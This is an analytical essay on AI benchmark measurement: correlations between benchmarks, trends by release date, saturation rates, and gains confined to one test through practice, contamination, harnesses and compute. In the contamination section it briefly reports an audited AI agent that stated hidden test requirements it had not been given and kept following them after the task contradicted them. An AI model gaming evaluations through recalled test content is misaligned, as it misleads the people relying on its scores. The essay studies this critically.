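The benchmark labels explained only part of the variation that the general factor did not. Flexible structures often fitted the data well even after Hardy and colleagues assigned the questions to benchmarks at random. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about labels in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using data from 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Scores on reasoning tests often moved with scores on knowledge tests as closely as with scores on other reasoning tests. In some cases, scores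 moved together more closely on two benchmarks with the same answer format than on two meant to measure the same ability.

Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks often ranked models quite differently, even when they were labelled as measuring the same thing. For example, accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. If "wider progress" includes safer behaviour, there may be no single quantity for a market price to predict.

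Some evidence suggests that ARC-AGI-2 also measures something that general benchmarks don't. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual puzzle test adapted from a human test. Scores on it correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 scores but at only 0.09 with an average of general benchmarks. But only six of the models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, so the true correlation with ARC-AGI-2 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.99.

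Krakauer argues that there are hidden trade-offs between skills. After he subtracted the first component from the scores of his 19 models, the ten correlations between tests averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. The subtraction itself explains most of the negative correlation. The first component weights the five tests nearly equally, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, and a high remainder on one test must be offset by low ones on others. Any five equally variable quantities with a fixed sum have a mean correlation of −0.25. The pattern among the pairs may still be informative, since MATH stayed positively correlated with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval.

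### Newer models are better at everything

The main objection to all these correlations is that they mix models from different years. Here are nine years of scores on two invented benchmarks.

| Year | Score on A | Gain on A | Score on B | Gain on B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | – | 5 | – |
| 1 | 24 | 14 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | 33 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 14 | 39 | 6 |
| 4 | 50 | 6 | 45 | 6 |
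| 5 | 64 | 14 | 59 | 14 |
| 6 | 70 | 6 | 73 | 14 |
| 7 | 84 | 14 | 79 | 6 |
| 8 | 90 | 6 | 85 | 6 |

Scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.99, but their yearly gains have a correlation of exactly zero. When A gains 14 in a year, B is as likely to gain 6 as 14, so early news of a good year for A wouldn't help anyone predict B's gain. A prediction-market price is meant to provide that kind of early news, so the 0.99 correlation between scores would not make a price on A useful for predicting how much B will gain that year.

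Real scores correlate with release date strongly enough to make this a serious problem. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between estimated capability and release date across 757 models. If two benchmarks each had a correlation of 0.88 with release date and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77. That is about as high as the correlations that Epoch, Ilić and Gignac, and Zhu found between real benchmarks.

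Epoch AI acknowledges the effect, noting that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Its METR data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The reading test Fiction.liveBench covers only models since December 2024, which leaves more room for its ranking to differ from those of other tests.

The shared rise in scores is in a sense real, because later models benefit from better data, methods and training. Zhu points out that removing the effect of date also removes real progress. Someone who only wants to know whether coding scores will be higher in two years can rely on the shared rise and doesn't need a prediction-market price.

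### What survives without the trend

Statisticians can remove a shared trend by comparing each model with the score expected for its release date. If *r*<sub>AB</sub> is the correlation between two benchmarks, and *r*<sub>A*t*</sub> and *r*<sub>B*t*</sub> are their correlations with date, the correlation that remains is

(*r*<sub>AB</sub> − *r*<sub>A*t*</sub> × *r*<sub>B*t*</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>A*t*</sub>²) × (1 − *r*<sub>B*t*</sub>²)).

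If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.80 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.70 with date, their partial correlation controlling for date is (0.80 − 0.49) / 0.51, or 0.61.

Krakauer and Zhu both made this adjustment, and Zhu reports the resulting fall in the mean correlation. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) adjusted for model size instead, using the parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for size, since bigger models do better on nearly every task.

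| Study | Sample | Adjustment | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer | 22 models, 4 benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
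| Kearns | Open models, parts of one benchmark | Model size | Mean correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Every row still has a common factor, though a smaller one. In Krakauer's five-benchmark sample, all ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. The lowest, 0.47, was between school arithmetic and graduate-level science. Zhu's percentages are shares of the variance that the tests have in common, so they can't be compared with Krakauer's. Zhu also had to extract three factors to calculate them, although the standard rules supported only one.

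The other estimates make no such adjustment, so Ilić and Gignac's 66%, Haznitrama and colleagues' 75%, Epoch's 0.79 and 0.68, and the ECI's good fit all include any effect of time.

Even after adjusting for release date, model size could still make scores move together, because a company may release a large and a small model on the same day, and the large one will usually score higher on every benchmark. Zhu tried to check for this among leading models and found that the amount of computing used in training explained little more after adjusting for date. The check covers only some of the models because companies keep many of their training compute figures secret.

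A remaining correlation of 0.71 makes one score a useful but imprecise predictor of the other. If deviations from the trend follow a bell curve, a model that is above trend on one test will be above trend on the other 75% of the time. This falls to 66% with a correlation of 0.47, and would be 50% if the tests were unrelated. The size of the deviation is harder to predict. At 0.71, knowing one score reduces the typical error in predicting the other by only about 30%.

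Krakauer also compared models from the same period, using MMLU, MATH, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven from the following six months. It accounted for 64% from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. He takes the fall as a sign that models had begun to specialise.

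The last figure is based on only four models. With four models, the first component must capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random, and it usually captures much more. The best models were also nearing the ceiling on several of these tests by then, so small differences between them might be noise rather than specialisation. Still, the comparison shows how strongly mixing models from different dates affects such figures. When Krakauer combined the same four models with the 18 earlier ones, the share returned to 93%.

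Most threshold contracts depend on the best score any system achieves, so agreement between benchmarks matters most among the very best models, where it seems to be weaker than across a whole leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on a leaderboard by their estimated general ability, and the new order had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the original. About 90% of the models in the original top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%. These were open models, many of them variants of each other, so the leading companies' systems may behave differently. Still, a record score on one benchmark is likely to include some ability or luck specific to that benchmark.

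Zhu's attempt to predict scores on work-like tests also suggests that a single factor misses some information. Zhu hid each of the four tests in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. With linear methods, which predicted best, three factors did better than one, but they reduced squared error by only about 4% of the hidden test's variance. With methods based on decision trees, three factors did worse than one. Someone who follows a single benchmark may therefore lose little in practice by ignoring further dimensions.

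None of these studies correlates period-to-period gains in the best scores on different benchmarks, which would be the closest match to the invented example. In the AI Digest results, the odds of solving a task grew 8.5-fold on Cybench in 2025 but only 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. In the ECI's formula, the logarithm of the growth in odds equals the benchmark's slope times the gain in capability. If both benchmarks measured the same capability, Cybench's slope would have to be about four times that of SWE-bench. That is possible, particularly since broken tasks may have held SWE-bench scores down, but skill at cyberattacks may also have grown faster than skill at repairing software. One year of data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and since most benchmarks remain informative for only a few years, yearly gains will never give more than a handful of data points for any pair.

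## Whether benchmarks saturate at the same pace and in what order

Scores on two benchmarks can rise together for years and still reach their ceilings at very different times. When AI systems solve FrontierMath Tier 4, correlations between models' scores won't show whether other hard tests are months or years behind, because correlations don't measure how far each score is from its ceiling or how fast it is rising.

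### Measuring a saturation rate

Suppose the best score on a benchmark follows an S-curve over time,

score = *L* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k* × (*t* − *t*<sub>50</sub>)</sup>),

where *t* is the number of months since launch, *L* is the ceiling, *t*<sub>50</sub> is the month when the score is half the ceiling, and *k* is the slope. With a ceiling of 100%, a slope of 0.4 means that the odds of solving a task grow by about half each month.

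Saturation speed could mean the time from launch until the best score reaches 90% of the ceiling, the slope *k*, or the time the score takes to rise from 10% to 80%. The table applies all three measures to invented benchmarks. Benchmark B's ceiling is 82% because its answer key contains errors.

| Benchmark | Score at launch | Ceiling | Launch to 90% of ceiling | Slope per month | From 10% to 80% |
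|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 9% | 100% | 12.9 months | 0.35 | 10.2 months |
| B | 0.5% | 82% | 14.6 months | 0.50 | 11.3 months |
| C | 1% | 100% | 17.0 months | 0.40 | 9.0 months |

A different benchmark is fastest on each measure. A reaches 90% of its ceiling soonest because it started closest to it, although it has the gentlest slope. B has the steepest slope but takes longest to go from 10% to 80%, since 80% is almost at its ceiling and the last few points come slowly. If all three ceilings were 100%, the time from 10% to 80% would be 3.58 / *k*, where *k* is the slope, so ranking the benchmarks by slope or by that time would give the same order.

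The time from a benchmark's launch to its saturation depends heavily on how hard the designers made the test, since scores on a very hard one may stay near zero for a year. The time the best score takes to rise from 10% to 80% avoids that problem and requires only two dates, but it can't be measured for a test whose best score starts above 10%. Both measures depend on release schedules, because the best score changes only when someone tests a better system.

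The slope uses more of the data but requires a good guess about the ceiling and the shape of the curve. Krakauer fitted curves to the running best score on five older benchmarks. An S-curve fitted best for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, with estimated ceilings of 94% and 92%. A straight line fitted best for GSM8K and MATH, so they have no S-curve slope to compare. For HumanEval, the best fit was a Gompertz curve, which levels off more gradually than it takes off, but the estimated ceiling was an impossible 104%. Each fit used only seven to ten points. On MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the three shapes fitted almost equally well after Krakauer penalised the more complicated ones, so it is unclear from these data which shape is right.

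### Sixty benchmarks at a single date

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for features that saturated benchmarks have in common. They call a benchmark saturated if the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems attainable. If the leading models are indistinguishable but could still score much higher, the benchmark has stagnated. Reaching the human level doesn't count as saturation, because models above that level may still differ.

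Their saturation index compares the best model's score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth-best model's, *s*<sub>5</sub>. For a test with *n* questions,

uncertainty = √((*s*<sub>1</sub> × (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>5</sub> × (1 − *s*<sub>5</sub>)) / √*n*),

index = *e*<sup>−((*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / uncertainty)²</sup>.

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread apart. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. The index's formula for sampling error divides by √*n* instead of the usual *n*, with which the largest tests would almost never count as saturated.

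The sample consisted of 60 text-only benchmarks. Many came from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and others from widely cited papers. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, including 14 with a saturation index of at least 0.9.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the rise in the index with age was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 90%, the index is 0.83 on a test of 100 questions and 0.16 on a test of 10,000, so only the shorter test counts as highly saturated.

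Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one that had resisted saturation, but the best score on ARC-AGI-2 has now reached 95.0%. Many designers keep their questions private to stop models from training on them. The study found no benefit from this, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so it could easily have missed a real one. Requiring written answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference either. Multilingual tests seemed to take longer to saturate than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more often saturated, but they were also about 21 months older.

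The researchers wanted to learn which benchmarks saturate faster, but their index describes each one at a single date, so the results are weaker evidence about speed than they seem. A nine-year-old benchmark that saturated in its first year can get the same value as one that saturated last month.

The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a solved test from one that no model can do. If the top five models score between 1% and 3% on 120 questions, the index is 0.89, which counts as high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that high values can occur at low scores. Someone holding a contract on a score of 90% therefore can't tell from a high index alone whether models are close to that score.

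### Four recent histories

The table gives an early and a recent best score for four benchmarks that often appear in prediction markets. Each slope comes from these two scores alone and assumes a ceiling of 100%, so it is a rough average over the period, not a fitted curve.

| Benchmark | Early score | Recent score | Months | Slope per month |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 (original problems) | 97.6%, September 2026 (corrected problems) | 14 | 0.47 |
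| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0%, May 2025 | 95.0%, September 2026 | 16 | 0.40 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 | 0.97 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 0.5%, March 2026 (before this harness) | 99.9%, September 2026 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 13.4%, early 2025 | 61.4%, September 2026 | About 19 | 0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, developer's figure | 13.4%, early 2025 | 74.2%, November 2026 | About 21 | 0.14 |

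FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2 have similar slopes, but a difference of one Tier 4 problem could change that. If GPT-6 Astra had solved one fewer, the Tier 4 slope would be 0.42 instead of 0.47. If it had solved one more, its score would have been 100%, and the formula would give an infinite slope. The corrected answer key also raised the Tier 4 score by an unknown amount, so 0.47 probably overstates how fast mathematical ability grew.

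Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, regardless of harness. ARC Prize offers a possible reason. The benchmark rewards solving each game in few actions, and once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. A model's score on a game can therefore jump from almost nothing to nearly full marks.

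Some of the rise came from the software around the models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture but scored poorly on these puzzle games. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six when given the same features as the Provider Adapter harness. A trader who had predicted Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score from its mathematics would have been badly wrong, though less so with those features enabled.

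Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen much more slowly than scores on ARC-AGI-2. At a slope of 0.12, going from 10% to 80% would take about 29 months, compared with nine for ARC-AGI-2. Humanity's Last Exam had the higher score in spring 2025 but the lower one in September 2026, so the order in which scores start to rise is a poor guide to the order in which tests saturate. One likely cause is the exam's mix of subjects. If some questions are fairly easy for a model and others extremely hard, the score starts rising early and keeps rising for a long time. Errors in the answer key could also slow the last gains by lowering the highest achievable score.

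A model can saturate one benchmark while scoring well below the maximum on another. At Astra's launch, OpenAI claimed that the model had saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test on which it scored 100%. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, although it led on Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3.

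Anthropic has since extended its lead on the exam. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型*, a Chinese news report on the launch, gives Anthropic's figures as 74.2% for Fable 5.2 and 57.2% for Astra. It doesn't specify whether the models could use tools, but 57.2% matches Astra's score with tools, so part of the rise from 61.4% to 74.2% may come from a change in test conditions.

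OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra a week later, and the ranking again depended on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the model came first on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research tasks, but second to Fable 5.2 on HLE-Diamond, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When companies have different strengths, how quickly a benchmark saturates depends partly on which company releases a model next. A strong OpenAI release might push a science test close to its ceiling while scores on Humanity's Last Exam rise little until Anthropic's next release.

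### Two benchmarks on one capability scale

Even if a single ability drove every score, benchmarks would not saturate at the same time. Three invented tests illustrate this, using the formula behind the ECI, in which a score depends on capability minus difficulty. The first test has a difficulty of 150 and the second 165, and both have a slope of 0.2 per point of capability. The third is as hard as the second but has a slope of only 0.1, because its questions vary more in difficulty.

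| Capability | Easier test | Harder test | Harder test with varied questions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 | 50% | 5% | 18% |
| 155 | 73% | 12% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 27% | 38% |
| 165 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% | 62% |
| 175 | 99% | 88% | 73% |

When capability rises from 150 to 155, the score on the easier test rises by 23 percentage points and the score on the harder test by only 7. The harder test's score rises by 23 points between 165 and 170, when the easier test's score has almost no room left to rise. If capability grows by 15 points a year, models reach each score on the harder test exactly one year after they reach it on the easier one. The two tests saturate at the same rate, whether measured by slope or by the time scores take to rise from 10% to 80%.

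The small early gain on the harder test is also difficult to distinguish from luck. If each test has 48 problems, a rise from 5% to 12% means going from about two correct answers to about six. That gain is 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, assuming results on separate problems are independent. The easier test's gain is 2.4 times its standard error.

A hard benchmark's score is therefore a late sign of progress, and only the price of a contract on that score could be an early sign. Suppose a contract pays if the best score on the harder test reaches 50% by the end of next year, which requires a capability of 165. Traders expect capability to be 162 by then, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so a fair price is 31 cents. A new model arrives that is 5 points better than they expected. If they raise their forecast for the deadline to 167, the fair price roughly doubles to 63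 cents, while the score on the harder test has risen from 5% to 12%.

But the traders may have learned how good the new model was from the easier test, where its score jumped from 50% to 73%. Anyone could have read that result for free on the same day. In this case the price leads the harder test's score by many months but not the easier test's.

The test with varied questions complicates the advice to watch easy tests for early signs of progress. It is as difficult as the harder test, yet its score is already 18% when the harder test's is 5%. Its score then rises more slowly, and is still 73% when the harder test's has reached 88%. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 changed order in much the same way. Predicting which test will saturate next therefore requires knowing how fast each score is rising as well as its current level.

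### Why the pace can look more uniform than it is

Designers usually make a new benchmark hard enough for current models to fail, and this alone can make saturation times look similar. Suppose designers always launch a test when the best model scores 5% on it, and each test has a slope of 0.2. Capability must then rise by 25.7 points to bring the score to 90%, whether the test's difficulty is 150 or 250. If capability rises 15 points a year, every test takes about 21 months to reach that score.

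Similar saturation times are weak evidence that benchmarks measure a common ability, because unrelated abilities could happen to improve at the same speed. Scores on a mathematics test and a translation test, with separate research teams behind each, could both go from 5% to 90% in 21 months. Large differences in saturation time are more informative, because they can't result from designers' habit of making tests on which models initially score near zero. The slow rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore a better clue about how tests differ than the near match between FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2.

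Histories of benchmarks also tend to cover the tests where models went from almost zero to almost perfect, and leave out those where scores have barely moved. FrontierMath Erdős, where Astra solved two of 68 open conjectures, could saturate quickly or stay near its present level for years. Leaving such tests out of an average makes saturation look faster and more regular than it is.

Companies also change which tests they report. In the newsletter review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi lists nine tests and indexes from OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2. The list omits FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam, though OpenAI had featured FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 only two months earlier. According to thezvi, OpenAI picked the graphs partly to look good and published others as well. The list also includes FrontierCode 2.0, on which Anthropic reports 49.1%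 for Fable 5.2, so scores on that test still have plenty of room to rise.

Companies that want to show what is new about a model have reason to drop solved tests. The record available for measuring saturation therefore often stops soon after the score passes 90%, and later corrections or independent runs may get little attention. Designers can also interrupt the record by changing the test. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 79 on a robotics test that Artificial Analysis describes as a research preview, and the firm is adding harder tasks. A lower score on the next version would not mean that models had become worse at robotics.

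Neither Akhtar and colleagues nor Krakauer correlates saturation rates between benchmarks. This is harder than correlating scores because dozens of models can take the same two tests, but each test has only one history of best scores and hence one rate, so a pair of tests gives only one data point. Researchers could instead calculate a separate rate for each company and check whether the companies that improved fastest on one test also improved fastest on the other. That would give perhaps five or six points per pair of tests, and each company would have to run both tests under the same conditions for a year or more. Researchers could also compare many pairs to see whether two mathematics tests have closer rates than a mathematics test and a coding test. With either method, they would have to account for the score at each test's launch, or they might measure how consistently designers choose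 tests that current models fail.

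## When a gain on one benchmark does not carry over

An accurate, fairly measured score can still rise solely because of what Hardy and colleagues' bifactor model represents as an ability specific to one benchmark. Practice aimed at the test, leaked questions, specialised software and heavy spending can produce such a gain.

### Practising for the test

To prevent memorisation in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept the official test tasks private and made each task different. Its launch paper for the third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could get round this without seeing a private task. The developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, most of the private tasks will resemble something the model has already practised.

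The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its main evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which colour, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does. This suggests that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't suggest that Google trained the model on millions of imitations.

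*PotARCin* (2026) suggests how much higher a model can score on familiar tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, produced the right grid in 87.6% of attempts on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but in only 64.0% of attempts on new tasks in the same style. The study also tested whether models could use each task's rule in five other ways, such as defining it, classifying examples by it and inverting it. Opus passed all five tests for 37.6% of the old tasks and 8.0% of the new ones. The new tasks may simply be harder, and there were only about 50 of them.

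Companies gain most from high scores on tests that customers, investors and journalists follow. A prediction market adds to that attention, but probably not by much, because the money traded on the FrontierMath contracts is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model. The overlap more likely arises because exchanges and AI companies both pick tests that are already famous. In either case, companies probably train for benchmarks with contracts more than for most others, so these benchmarks are not a random sample.

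Practice for a test can still build abilities that are useful elsewhere. ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 broke through. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, other benchmarks were saturated by then. The foundation argues that the same ability later made coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex commercially successful. If so, o3's result on the test was an early sign of wider progress. However, ARC Prize is judging its own test in hindsight. Its evidence of heavy practice also comes from a later model than o3, so the first large rise on a benchmark may be more informative than later ones.

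### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well because the test questions were in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four openly available base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. For each of 20 benchmarks, the researchers showed each model a few examples and let it continue the text. Some models wrote out full test questions that were not in the prompt, including the options and answers.

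The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. On average, scores fell by 1.3 points for Hy3-preview, 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 5.0 for MiMo-V2.5 and 16.6 for ERNIE-5.5-Flash. These figures may overstate the effect of the leaks, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, or understate it, because a model can benefit from a question that it doesn't reproduce word for word.

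The paper also cites recent audits of an AI agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements it had not been given. Its predecessor never did this. The newer agent kept following the requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them, so it was probably recalling them from training.

Close copies of benchmark questions are harder to find than exact ones. A model can learn the same solution from a mathematics question with new names and wording, but a filter that looks for matching text will miss it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) trained models on such copies, in about the proportions in which they occur naturally. Scores rose even on questions from the same benchmark that had no copy in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. This is close to a direct demonstration of a gain confined to one benchmark.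 Holding back some of the benchmark's questions as a check, a common safeguard, would not reveal the problem, because scores on those questions would improve too.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) argues that leaked test questions do little harm to comparisons between models. Rankings based on the original questions and on paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997. Two separate checks agreed that a model had benefited unusually in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. On this evidence, contamination could raise a score enough to change the outcome of a threshold contract but would seldom change the winner of a ranking contract.

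But a model that has trained on reworded questions should do well on both the originals and the paraphrases, so this method would miss much of what the soft-contamination study found. The spread from 1.3 to 16.6 points among the four base models also suggests that leaks affect some recent models far more than others.

Nobody knows how much of the overall rise in scores comes from such copies. In Manifold's *Does hidden interpolation explain >25% of AI progress?* (2025), traders bet on whether such copies explain more than a quarter of the ECI's rise from 2023 to 2026. The market's creator estimated the share at 35% in December 2025 and noted that at least 7 of the 30 questions on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, were online before the competition. Traders gave Yes a 43% chance. The market resolves on what the creator believes at the end of 2026, so the price is partly a guess about one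 person's opinion.

### Software built for one kind of task

A company or researcher can raise a score without changing the model. In early tests of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the TR87 environment without a harness, and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that let it write Python code to search its record of past moves. On another environment, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

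The Decoder describes TR87 as a known environment and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, but *ARC-AGI-3* states that the researchers built their harnesses around three other environments and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time. Both TR87 and BP35 should therefore have been new to them. The harness carried over almost perfectly to TR87 and not at all to BP35. This is weaker evidence of tailoring than The Decoder's account suggests, but a score on one environment is still a poor guide to the score on another.

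The foundation itself released a program tailored entirely to the 25 public environments. It scores 100% on all of them by replaying the moves of human players. For this reason, the foundation never uses public environments for official scores.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that works on more than one test. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and the harness replays every past move through the program and reports any mistakes. The model can then search for a plan inside the program instead of experimenting in the game. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

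| Test | Model | Comparison harness | Schema |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| DiG-bench, games won out of 21 | GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 11 | 19 |
| DiG-bench, games won out of 21 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 19 | 21 |

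On a third test, MazeBench, Astra with Schema matched the median of the 50 best human players. These results show that a harness can be general, but only within a family of tests, since all three require the player to discover hidden rules. Zeng and colleagues also used only the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which are easier than the private ones.

Some improvements are more general still. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by turning on two settings that ChatGPT and Codex already use. The foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses to move into the models, as step-by-step reasoning did with OpenAI's o1. Ideas are already spreading among contestants. The entry that won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's open-source competition works much like the Duke harness but uses a small open model (ARC Prize, 2026).

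### Scores bought with computation

A record score may have little effect on ordinary work if it took more computation than most users would pay for. Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they completed.

A more expensive run doesn't always score higher. In the Standard harness, Astra scored far higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the low one, but the run cost $26,098 instead of $38,166. One likely reason is that a model that works out the rules sooner needs fewer moves. Schema also cut the cost of each level cleared on DiG-bench from $4.00 to $3.40.

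Research mathematics provides a clearer example of paying for a higher score. First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, published its third test's results on 14 October. Mathematicians supplied ten research problems with unpublished solutions of at most 12 pages. Five AI systems each had 24 hours and no human help, and thirty experts met to grade the anonymised answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports how many problems each system got right.

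| System | Model | Correct out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra in an academic team's harness | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested directly | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | – | 4 | – |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

Astra's seven solutions cost about $5 each. ProofCouncil's two extra solutions cost another $1,852, or $926 each. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics, and these figures give that concern some support.

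However, the price of a given result can fall quickly. In the previous batch, ProofCouncil solved seven problems for $3,200. Astra alone has since solved seven for about a ninetieth of that. The comparison is rough because the problems and scoring rules changed, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes the harness, reports that the developers had not tried to reduce costs and thought a cheaper version could do about as well. High costs may therefore delay wider use by months rather than prevent it.

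### The open-weight system that solved nothing

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones on general benchmarks. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Kimi K3 scores 44 and Astra 53. Astra solved seven problems and the Kimi system none, a wider gap than one would expect from those figures alone.

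First Proof's reviewers judged the Kimi system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, so it appears to be at least half a year behind in this kind of mathematics.

Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, even with only ten problems. Astra solved seven problems that the Kimi system missed, and the Kimi system solved none that Astra missed. If the two were equally able, the chance that all seven differences would favour Astra is 1 in 128.

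A hard test can also make a small lag look large. Suppose capability grows by 15 points a year on the ECI, or 5 points every four months. On a test with a slope of 0.2, a system 5 points behind Astra should solve between four and five of the ten problems and would miss all ten only 0.2% of the time. On a test with a slope of 0.4, it should solve two or three and would miss all ten about 6% of the time. A four-month lag could produce this result, but only if the test is steep and the system was unlucky.

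The result comes from only one open-weight model in one harness, and no one can tell how much of the failure was due to the model and how much to the harness. Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web, while the other two systems apparently could not. Siege declined to answer five problems but solved three without web access, so the lack of access can't be the whole explanation. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

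*Embodied First Exam* (2026), which tests agents that act through a physical or simulated body, shows a similar but less consistent gap. Three closed systems solved between 24.1% and 33.6% of its 456 standard tests, while Kimi 3.1 Pro solved 10.1%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is also closed, solved only 6.4%. In another setting, Kimi 3.1 Pro scored 37.6%, close to Gemini 4 Argon's 42.7%. A model's lag evidently depends a great deal on the task, even when it is a few months on a general index.

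### From code to released software

Software is the best place to look for progress outside tests, because programmers took up AI early and leave dated records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from exactly one year earlier, because many people in a same-year comparison group might have used AI privately.

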